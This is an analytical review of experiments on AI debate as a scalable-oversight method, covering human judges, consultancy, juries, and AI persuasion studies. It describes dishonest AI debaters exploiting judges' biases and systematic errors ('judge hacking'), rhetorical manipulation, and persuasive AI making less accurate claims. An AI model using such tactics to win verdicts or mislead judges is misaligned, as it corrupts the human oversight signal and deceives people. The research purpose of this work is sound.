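The most worrying cases are the 140 consultancies in which the judge began with the right answer and GPT-4o argued against it. After a chat of a few minutes, the judge gave up the right answer in 71 of them (51%), even though the researchers had selected judges for their firm views on the subject. Mainstream judges gave it up 61% of the time and sceptics 39%.

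In Rahman and colleagues' study, judges switched to the consultant's side in 60% of the sessions where it disagreed with them. The judges' accuracy fell in those sessions because most of them had started out right, so most of the consultants who disagreed were wrong. This looks more like the excessive trust in AI that Recchia and colleagues found than like people defending their opinions, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement from a consultant "frequently triggers resistance".

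Sceptics were better at telling right consultants from wrong ones. They ended up agreeing with a right consultant almost as often as mainstream judges did (82% against 86%), but with a wrong consultant much less often (53% against 71%). People who distrust official accounts of the pandemic may also be warier of a confident AI. The study was not designed to test this, and with 34 people in each group, the difference could be due to a few individuals.

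Every debate also includes an AI arguing for the wrong answer, so comparing debates with these one-sided sessions shows the effect of adding an opponent. Debate made both sides less persuasive, but it weakened the wrong side more. A consultant arguing for the wrong answer changed the minds of 51% of the judges who had been right, compared with 15% for a debater. A consultant arguing for the right answer corrected 75% of the judges who had been wrong, compared with 45% for a debater.

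This is some support for the truth advantage, the assumption that the true answer is easier to defend. One could object that judges with wrong answers were probably less sure of them to begin with, which would make them easier to move whichever side had the better case. The results by initial confidence in the claim mostly answer this objection:

| Initial confidence | Right answers lost, debate | Right answers lost, consultancy | Wrong answers corrected, debate | Wrong answers corrected, consultancy |
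|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low (0–40) | 11.8% | 40.7% | 61.5% | 53.6% |
| Moderate (40–70) | 20.2% | 35.6% | 50.0% | 46.5% |
| Strong (70–100) | 13.1% | 26.7% | 33.3% | 41.9% |

At every level of confidence, judges in a debate were at least twice as likely to abandon a wrong answer as a right one. This suggests that the honest debater had the easier job, at least when GPT-4o argued both sides and both could cite published sources.

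The bottom row, which is the most relevant to people with strong beliefs, covers judges who began both confident and wrong. Only a third of them changed their answer after a debate. Consultancy corrected slightly more, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.29). The low rate doesn't prove that these judges were stubborn, because even a fair judge who is very sure needs more evidence to change sides, as the speed-camera example showed. But training on their verdicts would still reward the wrong debater about two times in three.

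The figures also support the concern of Kenton and colleagues that consultancy is too easy to beat. If judges followed a more reliable consultant as readily as they followed this one, they would do better with consultancy than with debate once the consultant was right more than about 70% of the time. Debate is worth having when nobody can vouch for the AI, the situation it was designed for. Someone with a fairly reliable assistant who only wants to know whether a claim about masks is true might do better by asking the assistant.

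### Confidence and the Brier score

Judges who are wrong do less damage if they know they might be. To measure this, Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and what turns out to be the case:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the stated probability that the answer is right, and o is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Someone who is 80% confident scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 when right and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 when wrong. Lower scores are better, and a person who always says 50% scores 0.25.

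Judges scored much better after debates (0.231) than after consultancies (0.335), where lower is better. But their score after debates was only slightly better than they would have got by answering 50% every time, and their score after consultancies was worse than that. They were overconfident under both procedures, most of all when they claimed to be more than 80% sure.

The Brier score also mixes calibration with accuracy. Judges who always say they are 80% confident score 0.22 if they are right 70% of the time and 0.28 if they are right 60% of the time. Debate judges were right 70% of the time and consultancy judges 60%, so greater accuracy alone could account for over half the difference in their scores.

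The confidence scale may also have distorted the calibration results. Some judges began with a confidence below 40 in their own answer. If that were a probability, they should have picked the other of the two options, so they probably meant that they felt unsure. If so, treating their ratings as probabilities makes them look worse calibrated than they were, although this would affect both procedures.

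Changes in confidence show more directly how consultancy misled people. Mainstream judges who began wrong and stayed wrong became, on average, 20.0 points more confident after a consultancy. Their confidence rose by 9.9 points after a debate, even though they had heard a capable opponent argue the correct case. Among sceptics who were right throughout, confidence rose by 16.7 points after a debate and by 10.4 after a consultancy.

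Rahman and colleagues also combined judges' verdicts and confidence into a single measure, which rises when judges grow more confident in a right answer or less confident in a wrong one. After debates, it rose by 15.3 points for mainstream judges and 14.6 for sceptics. After consultancies, it fell by 12.6 points for mainstream judges and rose by 6.9 for sceptics, though the sceptics' rise could be due to chance.

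When sessions are counted instead of points, sceptics moved toward the right answer in 60% of debates and 50% of consultancies, a difference that chance would produce only about 3% of the time. This is the best evidence that debate helps sceptics more than consultancy does. It is compatible with the inconclusive result for their verdicts, because a judge who goes from 90% to 60% sure of a falsehood has become much less confident without changing sides. That shift improves the judge's own understanding but does nothing for training, since the judge still votes for the wrong debater.

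### Did the two groups really respond differently?

According to the abstract, debate's benefit was greatest for judges with mainstream beliefs. Supporting this claim requires a test of whether the gap between debate and consultancy differs between the two groups of judges (an interaction test). It isn't enough for the gap to be statistically significant in one group and not the other, because two gaps of similar size can fall on either side of the significance threshold.

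Rahman and colleagues compared the groups' odds of being right using logistic regression, which models the chance of a right answer, and adjusted for each judge having completed several sessions. After consultancies, mainstream judges' odds were 0.70 times the sceptics' odds. After debates they were 1.10 times the sceptics' odds, so the groups were practically level.

In a model covering both procedures, switching from consultancy to debate multiplied mainstream judges' odds by about one and a half times as much as it multiplied the sceptics' (interaction 1.55, 95% confidence interval 0.87 to 2.74, p = 0.13). The interval includes 1, which would mean that both groups benefited equally.

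The experiment therefore does not establish that debate helps mainstream judges more than sceptics, that it helps both groups equally, or that it "equalizes performance across belief groups", as one of the paper's headings puts it. The interval is consistent with no difference in effect between the groups, and also with an effect on the odds nearly three times as large in one group as in the other. A study with a few dozen people in each group was unlikely to produce a much narrower interval.

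A second problem is that the experiment grouped judges by their general outlook, not by whether they welcomed the truth about each claim. Sceptics' first answers were only two to four points less accurate than the other group's. If the claims had been central to what divides the groups, the sceptics would probably have started much further behind. Many of the mistakes probably came from ordinary gaps in knowledge about aerosols or antibodies, which either group could have and which a sceptic could correct without giving up anything they care about.

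A more informative analysis would look only at claims whose true answer goes against the judge's own side, such as a finding in favour of vaccines for a sceptic, or one against a popular precaution for a mainstream judge. If judges in those debates were still about three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, that would be strong evidence that debate can overcome the motive to favour one's own side. Without that analysis, the experiment shows that debate can help people who hold strong beliefs, but not that it corrects those beliefs.

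### How much weight the result can bear

The 896 sessions came from only 68 people, and sessions with the same person are not independent evidence. If a few judges were unusually gullible, each would add several harmful changes to the count. The regression allows for this, but some of the other tests do not. For example, the reported result for harmful changes among mainstream judges matches a calculation that treats all 459 of their sessions as unrelated. Each claim also appeared in between three and four debates on average. The overall ten-point gap is probably large enough to survive a moderate correction, but the results for smaller groups of sessions are less secure.

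GPT-4o is an old model, released in 2024, and Rahman and colleagues only instructed it to argue, without training it to win debates. They had two AI models classify the persuasion techniques it used, and both classifications showed that it relied mainly on conflicting evidence, which appeared in about two-thirds of debates and roughly half of consultancies. Appeals to emotion, personal stories and attempts to build rapport were rare. This is reassuring about GPT-4o, but training on verdicts rewards any technique that persuades judges, and a debater that had learned to flatter sceptics or frighten mainstream judges might do better with a false claim than GPT-4o did.

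Some sceptics would also reject the answer key, because its labels rest on scientific journals, which many people with sceptical views of COVID-19 distrust. They would see a change that the study counts as beneficial as a move toward the establishment's opinion. That objection doesn't make the labels wrong, and journals are a far better guide to the effectiveness of a cloth mask than anyone's politics. But people who don't already trust the key can conclude only that debate brings judges closer to the published research, and they may not see that as a benefit.

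Judges changed their answer in 26% of debates and 37% of consultancies, and debate looks good here only once those changes are sorted into harmful and beneficial ones. The experimenters could not have sorted them if the same people had debated whether a government should ever force anyone to wear a mask, because questions of value have no answer key. Fewer changes of mind might then mean that debate protects people from manipulation, or that hearing both sides gives everyone an excuse to keep their view. At most, the result suggests that a debate about a mask mandate would help judges hold on to the facts they already had right.

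It is also unclear how much of the gain came from arguing. Judges saw either a debate or a consultancy, and no third group read the sources without any arguments. Debate judges saw two sets of citations instead of one, so they may have done better just because they saw more of the evidence. Kenton and colleagues did find that AI judges performed better with the original article than with a debate about it. Giving some judges the same sources and the same 11 minutes, but no arguments, would show whether the debaters add anything.

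Rahman and colleagues took the final measurement as soon as the session ended and describe no follow-up, so the experiment doesn't show whether the new beliefs lasted. This hardly matters for training, which needs only the verdict, but it matters a good deal if the aim is to leave people better informed.

The study also tested AI judges on the claims. Some played characters with the participants' demographic traits and beliefs, and the best of these reached 78.5% accuracy after debates, compared with 70.1% for people. They agreed with the people they were imitating only about two-thirds of the time, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how human judges behave.

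### Claims about climate change

In the first version of the study, from June 2025, only AI judges assessed claims about climate change. According to the abstract of the final version, which appeared at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS later that year, human judges assessed climate claims too, and debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

The 10-point gap matches the overall result for COVID-19, so the 4-point gap is presumably for climate. The climate gap would then be smaller than the 4.7-point gap among COVID-19 sceptics, which was within the range of chance. As the results for mainstream judges showed, a gap between debate and consultancy can also arise because consultancy misleads people, not only because debate informs them.

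## Does the benefit hold on other subjects and with panels of judges?

Rahman and colleagues chose judges who already held firm views about the pandemic. Debate might work differently on subjects people have barely thought about, and several judges might avoid mistakes that one judge makes alone. Carro and colleagues tested both possibilities with 507 people. Their data suggest that reading a debate makes people about ten percentage points more accurate on unfamiliar subjects, less than the sixteen points reported in the paper's abstract. A vote among three judges may add a little more.

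### Ten unfamiliar subjects

Carro and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of claims about ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, nuclear fusion, quantum computers and images of black holes. For each subject, they also wrote one true and one false general belief. The false belief about supersonic aircraft is that nobody has managed to build one that flies reliably at that speed. Each specific pair follows the same split. For example, a judge might have to choose between these two claims:

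- The United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market.
- The United States paid for exploratory research in the 1970s and then concluded that such flights weren't viable.

Participants first picked one of the two general beliefs, then picked one of the two specific claims and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Next they read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which each wrote three arguments of up to 100 words, and picked a claim again. Each person judged only one debate, so a few unusual people could affect the results less than in the study by Rahman and colleagues. Carro and colleagues also kept the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs roughly equal, removing responses at random if necessary.

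The rules required the dishonest debater to argue consistently from the false general belief, which made its job harder than it might be elsewhere. In the supersonic debate, it had to claim that no reliable supersonic airliner existed while its opponent described Concorde's commercial flights. A debater that could choose its own falsehood would probably pick a more plausible one. Even with this constraint on the dishonest debater, 42% of the judges in the main debate group chose the wrong claim after reading the arguments.

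### How much of the gain was luck?

Three groups of people read a debate about the claim they were judging. The first group then gave a final verdict. The other two went on to discuss the claim, but they gave a verdict before the discussion began. Up to that point, all three groups had followed the same procedure, so they amount to three runs of one experiment. The percentages that Carro and colleagues report convert into these numbers of people:

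| Group | People | Right before | Right after | Wrong to right | Right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 | 4 |
| Debate, before discussion with people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 21 | 7 |
| Debate, before discussion with AI judges | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 18 | 14 |
| All debate groups | 324 | 48.5% | 58.6% | 58 | 25 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 16 | 18 |

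The main result in the abstract comes from the first row. Its p-value is 0.028 after correcting for the number of tests, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But this group's accuracy before the debate was below the 50% expected from guessing, which could easily happen by chance with 92 people. Those with false general beliefs were right only 20% of the time before the debate, compared with 30% to 38% in the other four experiments.

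An unlucky group tends to do better on a second attempt even if nothing useful happened in between, an effect called regression to the mean. A quarter of the debate-only group changed their answer. If they had switched regardless of whether they were right, 13 or 14 of the 54 who were wrong would have switched, along with 9 or 10 of the 38 who were right, and the group would have gained about four points. It gained sixteen, so regression to the mean can explain only part of the improvement.

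Sampling error is a bigger problem. The 95% confidence interval for the group's final accuracy runs from about 47% to 68%, so the results from these 92 people aren't enough to show that judges do better than guessing after a debate. The combined results are more convincing. The 324 people started close to 50%, which leaves little room for regression to the mean, and gained ten points, with an interval of roughly five to sixteen. Their final accuracy was also reliably above chance. The separate groups gained sixteen, eleven and four points, which is about as much variation as you'd expect by chance in groups of this size, so ten points is a better estimate than sixteen.

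Accuracy improved the most among people with false general beliefs, rising from 20% to 44% in the debate-only group, while people with true ones went from 62% to 70%. But those with false beliefs had more room to improve, and their accuracy never exceeded 48% in any procedure. Training an AI system on their verdicts alone would therefore still reward the wrong debater more often than the right one.

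Weaker AI judges in the same study did not consistently gain from debate. But *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that debate beat consultancy for AI judges above a threshold of ability, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that an extra rebuttal turn partly made up for a weaker AI judge.

### Did debate beat consultancy?

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, based on a separate before-and-after test of the judges in each procedure. A significant change with debate and an insignificant one with consultancy don't establish that the two procedures differ in their effect. The same problem applies to the comparison of mainstream and sceptical judges in the COVID-19 study.

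The direct comparison between debate and consultancy is less clear. The debate-only group finished nine points ahead of the consultancy group, with an interval from about 6 points behind to 24 ahead. The difference in gains was larger, at nearly 19 points (p ≈ 0.03, without correcting for other tests), but this measure favours the debate-only group because it started lower by chance. With all three debate groups included, the difference in gains shrinks to about 13 points (p ≈ 0.10). Debate probably did better than consultancy, but 80 consultancies are too few to be sure.

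The clearest difference was among people who started with the right answer: 44% abandoned it after a consultancy, compared with 16% after a debate. A gap that large would very rarely arise by chance, although someone could have chosen this comparison after seeing the data. Among people who started with the wrong answer, 41% corrected it after a consultancy and 35% after a debate.

In Rahman and colleagues' study too, the second AI helped mainly by keeping people from giving up right answers. People did correct their judgments after debates in Carro and colleagues' paper, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, but they did so at least as often after a consultancy.

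Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with 58 to 68 in the debate-only group.

### A related claim that nobody debated

Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then judged a different claim about the same subject. For example, after reading about American policy on supersonic flight, they might judge whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial or a test flight. Someone who had learned from the debate that supersonic airliners existed could work out the answer.

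These people chose correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the original claim before the debate. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of debate carries over to related claims, which would mean that people learn something about the subject rather than just choose the better-argued of two sentences. However, the improvement is not statistically significant, and the interval for final accuracy (49% to 67%) includes 50%. The questions before and after the debate were also different, so the second may have been easier.

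Final accuracy was almost the same whether people judged the debated claim or a related one. But the interval for the difference runs from 13 points worse on the related claim to 15 points better, so the benefit may not have carried over in full. The claims were also designed so that one general belief pointed to the answer to both. In a real controversy, someone could accept that one vaccine is safe and still have reasons to doubt another.

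### How political subjects differ

Carro and colleagues chose subjects that few people know well. They wanted questions that could be answered clearly, and they note that subjects on which people hold strong beliefs, such as polarised political issues, often don't have clear answers. Familiarity with a subject also affects confirmation bias, so they wanted to know whether debate helps when prior beliefs are weaker.

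Participants' beliefs were weak. Before the procedures, average confidence was below 60 out of 100 in most groups, and people's general belief matched the specific claim they chose only about two-thirds of the time. Someone who thinks nobody ever built a supersonic airliner probably has no stake in the question. In the formula for a fair judge, that person has a mistaken prior belief but little motive to discount the evidence.

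When a claim is tied to political identity, people may have heard both sides' arguments many times, so a debate tells them less that is new. Changing their minds may also lower their standing among friends. And they are likely to make the same mistakes as others on their side, which makes it harder for a panel to correct those mistakes. For example, people who oppose gun control will tend to make the same mistakes about it, while a person's mistake about quantum computers may be a private guess.

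People with weak beliefs were not especially easy to correct. In this study, 35% of judges who started out wrong corrected themselves, compared with 45% in the COVID-19 debates run by Rahman and colleagues, where beliefs were firmer. This difference doesn't show that firm beliefs are easier to change, because the COVID-19 debaters could cite sources the researchers supplied, and the judges could question the debaters.

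Neither experiment included value questions. Carro and colleagues explain that a debate about a subjective question might change judges' views without showing whether their judgment had improved. They plan to study such questions separately, using measures such as bias and fairness instead of accuracy.

### What a vote among three judges adds

To study panels, Carro and colleagues regrouped verdicts they had already collected. They formed 72 groups of three from 216 people who had read the same debates. Group members never met, and the researchers just counted their votes. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by each judge's stated confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%, the highest figure for any procedure with human judges. Both improvements are significant (p = 0.028).

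The evidence for weighting votes by confidence is weak. After the debate, 47 of the 72 groups were right under weighted voting and 45 under simple voting, and both totals were 14 higher than before the debate. It is also uncertain how much either method improves on a single judge, who was right 58.6% of the time, because the margin of error with 72 groups is about eleven points.

There is a mathematical reason to expect some improvement, however. If each of three judges is right with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability:

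p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The first term covers the case in which all three are right, and the second covers the three ways in which exactly two are. With p at 59%, the formula gives 63%, very close to the 62.5% that Carro and colleagues found. The same reasoning works for larger panels:

| Each judge is right | 3 judges | 7 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 87% | over 99% |
| 59% | 63% | 69% | 97% |
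| 44% | 41% | 37% | 11% |

The rows correspond roughly to how accurate people with true general beliefs, everyone, and people with false general beliefs were after a debate. Voting raises accuracy when judges are right more than half the time and lowers it when they are right less than half the time. Results from the real panels were much the same. Simple voting was right in 83% of groups where most members had started with a true general belief, but in only 42% of those where most had started with a false one.

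The last column also overstates the benefit of larger panels. All the members read the same debate, so an argument that misleads one will probably mislead others, and their mistakes won't be independent. Adding more judges from the same population won't remove these shared errors.

### Why discussion added nothing

In one experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate in an online chat for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator encouraging everyone to take part. Accuracy went from 63.0% before the discussion to 62.2% after it, because six people switched to the right answer and seven switched away from it, but average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI judges, one arguing for each claim. Human accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be chance.

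One likely reason is that the participants had little to tell each other, since they had all read the same debate and few knew much else about the subject. Discussion can also remove the independence that makes voting useful. If one person persuades the other two, the panel's three votes reflect only one person's judgment. Carro and colleagues saw this pressure to conform most clearly in panels of identical AI judges, where those in the minority changed their answer about three times as often as those in the majority (25% against 8%). Being right did not make judges in the minority less likely to change.

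But the human results don't prove that voting is better than discussion, because they compare the accuracy of individuals after discussion with the accuracy of group votes. If the people in the chat rooms had voted after their discussion, the majority vote might also have been more accurate than the individuals were.

Discussion has improved accuracy in other settings. Carro and colleagues cite an experiment by Navajas and colleagues (2018) in which one-minute discussions in small groups produced more accurate answers than combining independent judgments. They also cite Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), who found that social influence made politically partisan crowds more accurate and less polarised. Discussion might therefore be more useful on a political claim than on an unfamiliar one, because people on different sides may know different facts.

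*Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists three questions about human raters that bear on panels: whether pooling their responses improves alignment, whether weighting those responses by confidence improves it, and whether raters should discuss their preferences first. Results from Carro and colleagues offer early evidence on all three, but only for small groups of strangers judging facts that few of them cared about.

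### Keeping only the confident verdicts

Another way to improve the training signal is to discard verdicts that judges are unsure of. Carro and colleagues tried this with the debate-only group and the people who later discussed the debate with each other. Overall, 61.3% of these judges' verdicts were right. Among the roughly 60 verdicts (about 28% of the total) with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were right, compared with about 56% of the rest.

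This difference is useful, but the method discards nearly three-quarters of the judges' verdicts. A quarter of the remaining verdicts are still wrong, and those errors are probably not random. On a politically charged question, the most confident judges may be the most partisan, and the filter would then remove the people who were most open to argument.

Confidence can also stop being a sign of accuracy when a debater manipulates the judge. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) reports an experiment in which, in many of the debates, a debater used a known cognitive bias to steer judges towards one side. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7, the highest levels, were right less than half the time, so keeping only the confident verdicts would have preserved many of the mistakes. In the 297 manipulated debates, each additional point of confidence was associated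 with 19% higher odds of choosing the side that the bias favoured, though only just significantly (p = 0.048).

The two results are compatible. In the debates that Carro and colleagues ran, people may have become confident because one case really was stronger. A debater trained to win confident verdicts would have a reason to make people confident by any means that worked. The large rise in confidence after consultancy shows that a false case can also make people confident, at least when nobody argues against it.

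### Dishonest debaters and diverse juries

So far the experiments have measured average accuracy on claims that researchers chose. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, consider a more dangerous case, judge hacking, in which debaters learn to exploit the judge's biases and mistaken beliefs instead of making the better argument. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that systematic errors by judges could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the risk. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* also treats such errors as a weak point of debate.

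In a recursive debate, like the one about counting primes, the debaters keep narrowing the dispute until the judge has to decide one small claim. Suppose a debate could end on any of 1,000 claims, and the judge is predictably wrong about 50 of them. The judge would be right about 95% of claims picked at random. But a dishonest debater that knows which 50 they are and can steer the debate to one of them will win every time, so the judge's average accuracy offers little protection.

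Suppose there are three jurors, each wrong about 50 of the 1,000 claims, and their mistakes are unrelated. At least two of them would be wrong about only around 7 claims. That leaves the dishonest debater fewer claims to exploit, although a capable one may still find them. The protection comes from the jurors making different mistakes, so if all three are wrong about the same 50 claims, the jury is as easy to exploit as a single judge.

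The experiment with human judges did not test this defence. Carro and colleagues assigned the debaters fixed claims, so a debater could not search for one that the judges would get wrong. They acknowledge that their results concern the average case, while Voudouris, Witte and Akata consider the worst case crucial. Carro and colleagues also did not compare diverse human panels with uniform ones, apart from sorting the panels by what most members believed at the start.

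To be useful on a disputed political fact, a jury would need to include people who would welcome each possible answer. Three people picked at random from a town where most residents hate speed cameras would often share the same mistake about them. A mixed jury would make that less likely, but only if some members would accept an answer they disliked. If everyone voted for their own side regardless of the debate, the verdict would depend only on who was on the jury.

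Diversity among judges has a different effect when the question is about values. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list biased judgment and contested values as two separate obstacles to human supervision of AI in *AI alignment is a human problem* (2026). A diverse jury can help with bias because mistakes in opposite directions may cancel out. But if jurors disagree about how much privacy is worth giving up to prevent a death on the road, there may be no mistake to cancel, and choosing a different jury could change the verdict without making it more or less accurate. UK AISI avoids this difficulty in its questions about pooling judges by assuming that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can see it immediately.

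## Can the more persuasive side win with the worse case?

Training debaters on judges' verdicts makes them better at winning debates. Judges benefit only if the extra skill helps the true side more than the false one. A 2024 experiment with AI judges suggested that it does. Researchers have since found that rhetorical devices and large numbers of claims can change people's opinions whether or not the case is sound. But they mostly tested persuaders who had no opponent, or whose opponent never responded to these tactics.

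### When better debaters made judges more accurate

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked judges about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read, as Michael and colleagues had done a year earlier. Their strongest debaters wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second AI model without access to the story picked the one it rated most likely to persuade a judge. The selection didn't use the answer key, so it didn't directly favour the correct answer.

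People who saw only a question about a story and two possible answers were right 60% of the time. Accuracy was 78% after a consultancy and 88% after a debate, close to the 89% or more that Khan's team expected from people who could read the story.

To see what happens as debaters improve, the researchers held a tournament among 20 debaters of varying skill, with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. They rated the debaters on the Elo scale, which chess players use. Each debater got one rating for defending right answers (R) and another for defending wrong ones (W). When a debater faces a copy of itself, the chance that the judge picks the right answer is:

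P(right) = 1 / (1 + 10^((W − R)/400))

Only the gap between the two ratings matters. Some invented ratings show how training could help or harm:

| | R | W | Judge is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 | 0 | 64% |
| Skill helps the true side more | 300 | 100 | 76% |
| Skill helps both sides equally | 300 | 200 | 64% |
| Skill helps the false side more | 200 | 300 | 36% |

The debaters in the last row are much more persuasive than the untrained ones, and the judge is usually wrong.

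In the tournament, the better a debater was overall, the larger its advantage when it defended the right answer, and judges became more accurate. In consultancy, more persuasive models made the judge less accurate, so having an opponent seems to have reversed the effect of skill. Accuracy fell in consultancy because selection improved the consultants' arguments for wrong answers more than their arguments for right ones. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models were already good at arguing for the truth and had more room to improve at arguing against it.

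But the rising trend comes from AI judges. The 88% figure for people comes from debates between the most persuasive models, so it can't show whether people also become more accurate as debaters improve.

The set-up also helped the honest debater by letting debaters quote the story and using software to mark which quotations were genuine. Without this tool, a dishonest debater could invent a version of the story in which its answer was right, and a judge who hadn't read the story couldn't tell. When the researchers removed the tool, AI judges became less accurate.

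The models also helped the truthful side by often conceding when they had to defend a wrong answer. The researchers reduced this by choosing plausible wrong answers and adjusting the instructions, but they say it remains unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. A concession may also weaken a side's case beyond the point conceded. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (2025), people rated an AI persuader as more persuasive when a second AI gave in to it than when the second AI resisted, although neither version differed reliably from a control condition. Some of the truthful side's advantage in the tournament may therefore have arisen because models of that period were bad at lying.

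But when people picked the wrong answer after a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. A more skilled honest debater would help prevent these mistakes.

### Rhetorical devices in detective debates

Results were much less encouraging when the evidence could plausibly support either answer. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu and colleagues gave each of 369 people a debate about a short detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent character whom the story's readers had suspected most. Both had to stick to the story's facts.

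In most of the debates, one side also used a rhetorical device: greater length, jargon, fallacious reasoning, or anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to give too much weight to whatever they hear first. Each device appeared equally often on the true and false sides, so the researchers could separate its effect from the effect of being right.

Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points toward the side using a device (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If judges would have split evenly on a plain debate, a debater using a device would win about 59% of the verdicts. If the opponent used it instead, that debater would win about 41%, so in a close debate the device could easily determine who wins.

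The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for extra length. Only about 75 people judged debates with each device, and none of the four effects was significant on its own. The experiment shows that the devices worked as a group, but not which ones contributed.

The 8.6 points are also probably more than these devices would typically produce. Liu and colleagues first showed every manipulated debate to six AI judges, then showed people only the debates where at least one AI judge switched toward the side using the device and none switched away. This selection may be more realistic for training, though, since a debater rewarded for winning would also keep only what works.

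### Does it help to speak first?

Judges in the detective debates were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so they chose the first speaker most of the time in both cases (63% and 59%).

An advantage for the first speaker would explain this, but so would differences between the stories. There were only four stories, and the debater accusing the culprit always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. If the innocent suspects in the second pair looked guiltier, judges would have made the same mistakes in either order. The sides using a device also did better when they spoke first, winning 67% of verdicts compared with 50%, but that comparison has the same weakness. Researchers would need to run each story in both orders to tell which explanation is right.

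In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the debaters wrote their statements for each round at the same time, and human judges showed little preference for either position. Taking turns may therefore matter more than which argument appears first on the page. But the two experiments differed in many other ways, including how clearly the evidence favoured one answer.

The average of 63% and 41% is 52%, about what guessing would achieve. The detective experiment had no group that judged the suspects without a debate, so it can't show whether the debates helped. But the contrast with 88% is a reason not to assume that people will do as well when both sides can give a plausible reading of the same facts, as they can in many political disputes.

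### What makes a lone AI persuasive

Outside debate research, much larger experiments have tested AI systems that argue for a position without an opponent. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 AI models discuss 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. Each model argued for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

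The models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to give facts and evidence. Agreement then moved by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when they were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Telling them to recast an issue in moral terms worked less well than that basic instruction. Tailoring arguments to the person's views and background added only 0.4 points on average. That small effect is somewhat reassuring for debates on contested questions, where one might expect a debater to tell sceptics and believers different things, but it doesn't show what a debater could learn to do after long training against particular judges.

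As the models became more persuasive, their claims became less accurate. The researchers checked more than 466,000 claims, mostly with an AI system that agreed closely with professional fact-checkers. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62% when it was told to use facts and evidence. The researchers also tried a version of the method used in the debate tournament, in which another model picked the reply most likely to persuade. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

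The persuasion doesn't seem to have depended on false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became less accurate, but participants were no more persuaded. The researchers therefore think the inaccuracy is more likely a by-product of persuasive methods than the reason those methods work. If so, a debater can tell the truth without becoming much less persuasive, though honesty won't help it much if the audience can't tell true claims from false ones.

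*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader across 18,978 conversations. The strongest human persuaders were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the policy issues and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than these debaters did.

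Much of that advantage came from volume. The AI systems averaged 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for the elite debaters. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human length and speed, the systems made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than elite debaters who had been coached on how the AI argued.

Across groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). This is a problem for the truth advantage, which depends on somebody noticing false claims, because in a conversation with one AI only the listener can notice them.

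Volume isn't the whole explanation, however. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, also found that AI was more persuasive than human campaigning. On whether undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition fees reserved for state residents, AI conversations raised support by 20.3 points, while a short campaign video raised it by 13.5. But when they reused the 2025 instruction to provide information, it made little difference on average and reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

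A strategy's effect also depends on what the persuader is trying to change. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), instructing the persuader to supply information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting people to sign a petition, though it still raised signing by 16 points. Judges in a debate choose between two cases, which differs from both reporting an attitude on a scale and taking political action, so none of these figures can predict how far a large number of claims would move a judge.

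### How long the changes last

Most of a conversation's effect on political attitudes fades within months. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the comparison with human experts, 2,782 people rated their attitudes again after five to ten months. The AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable.

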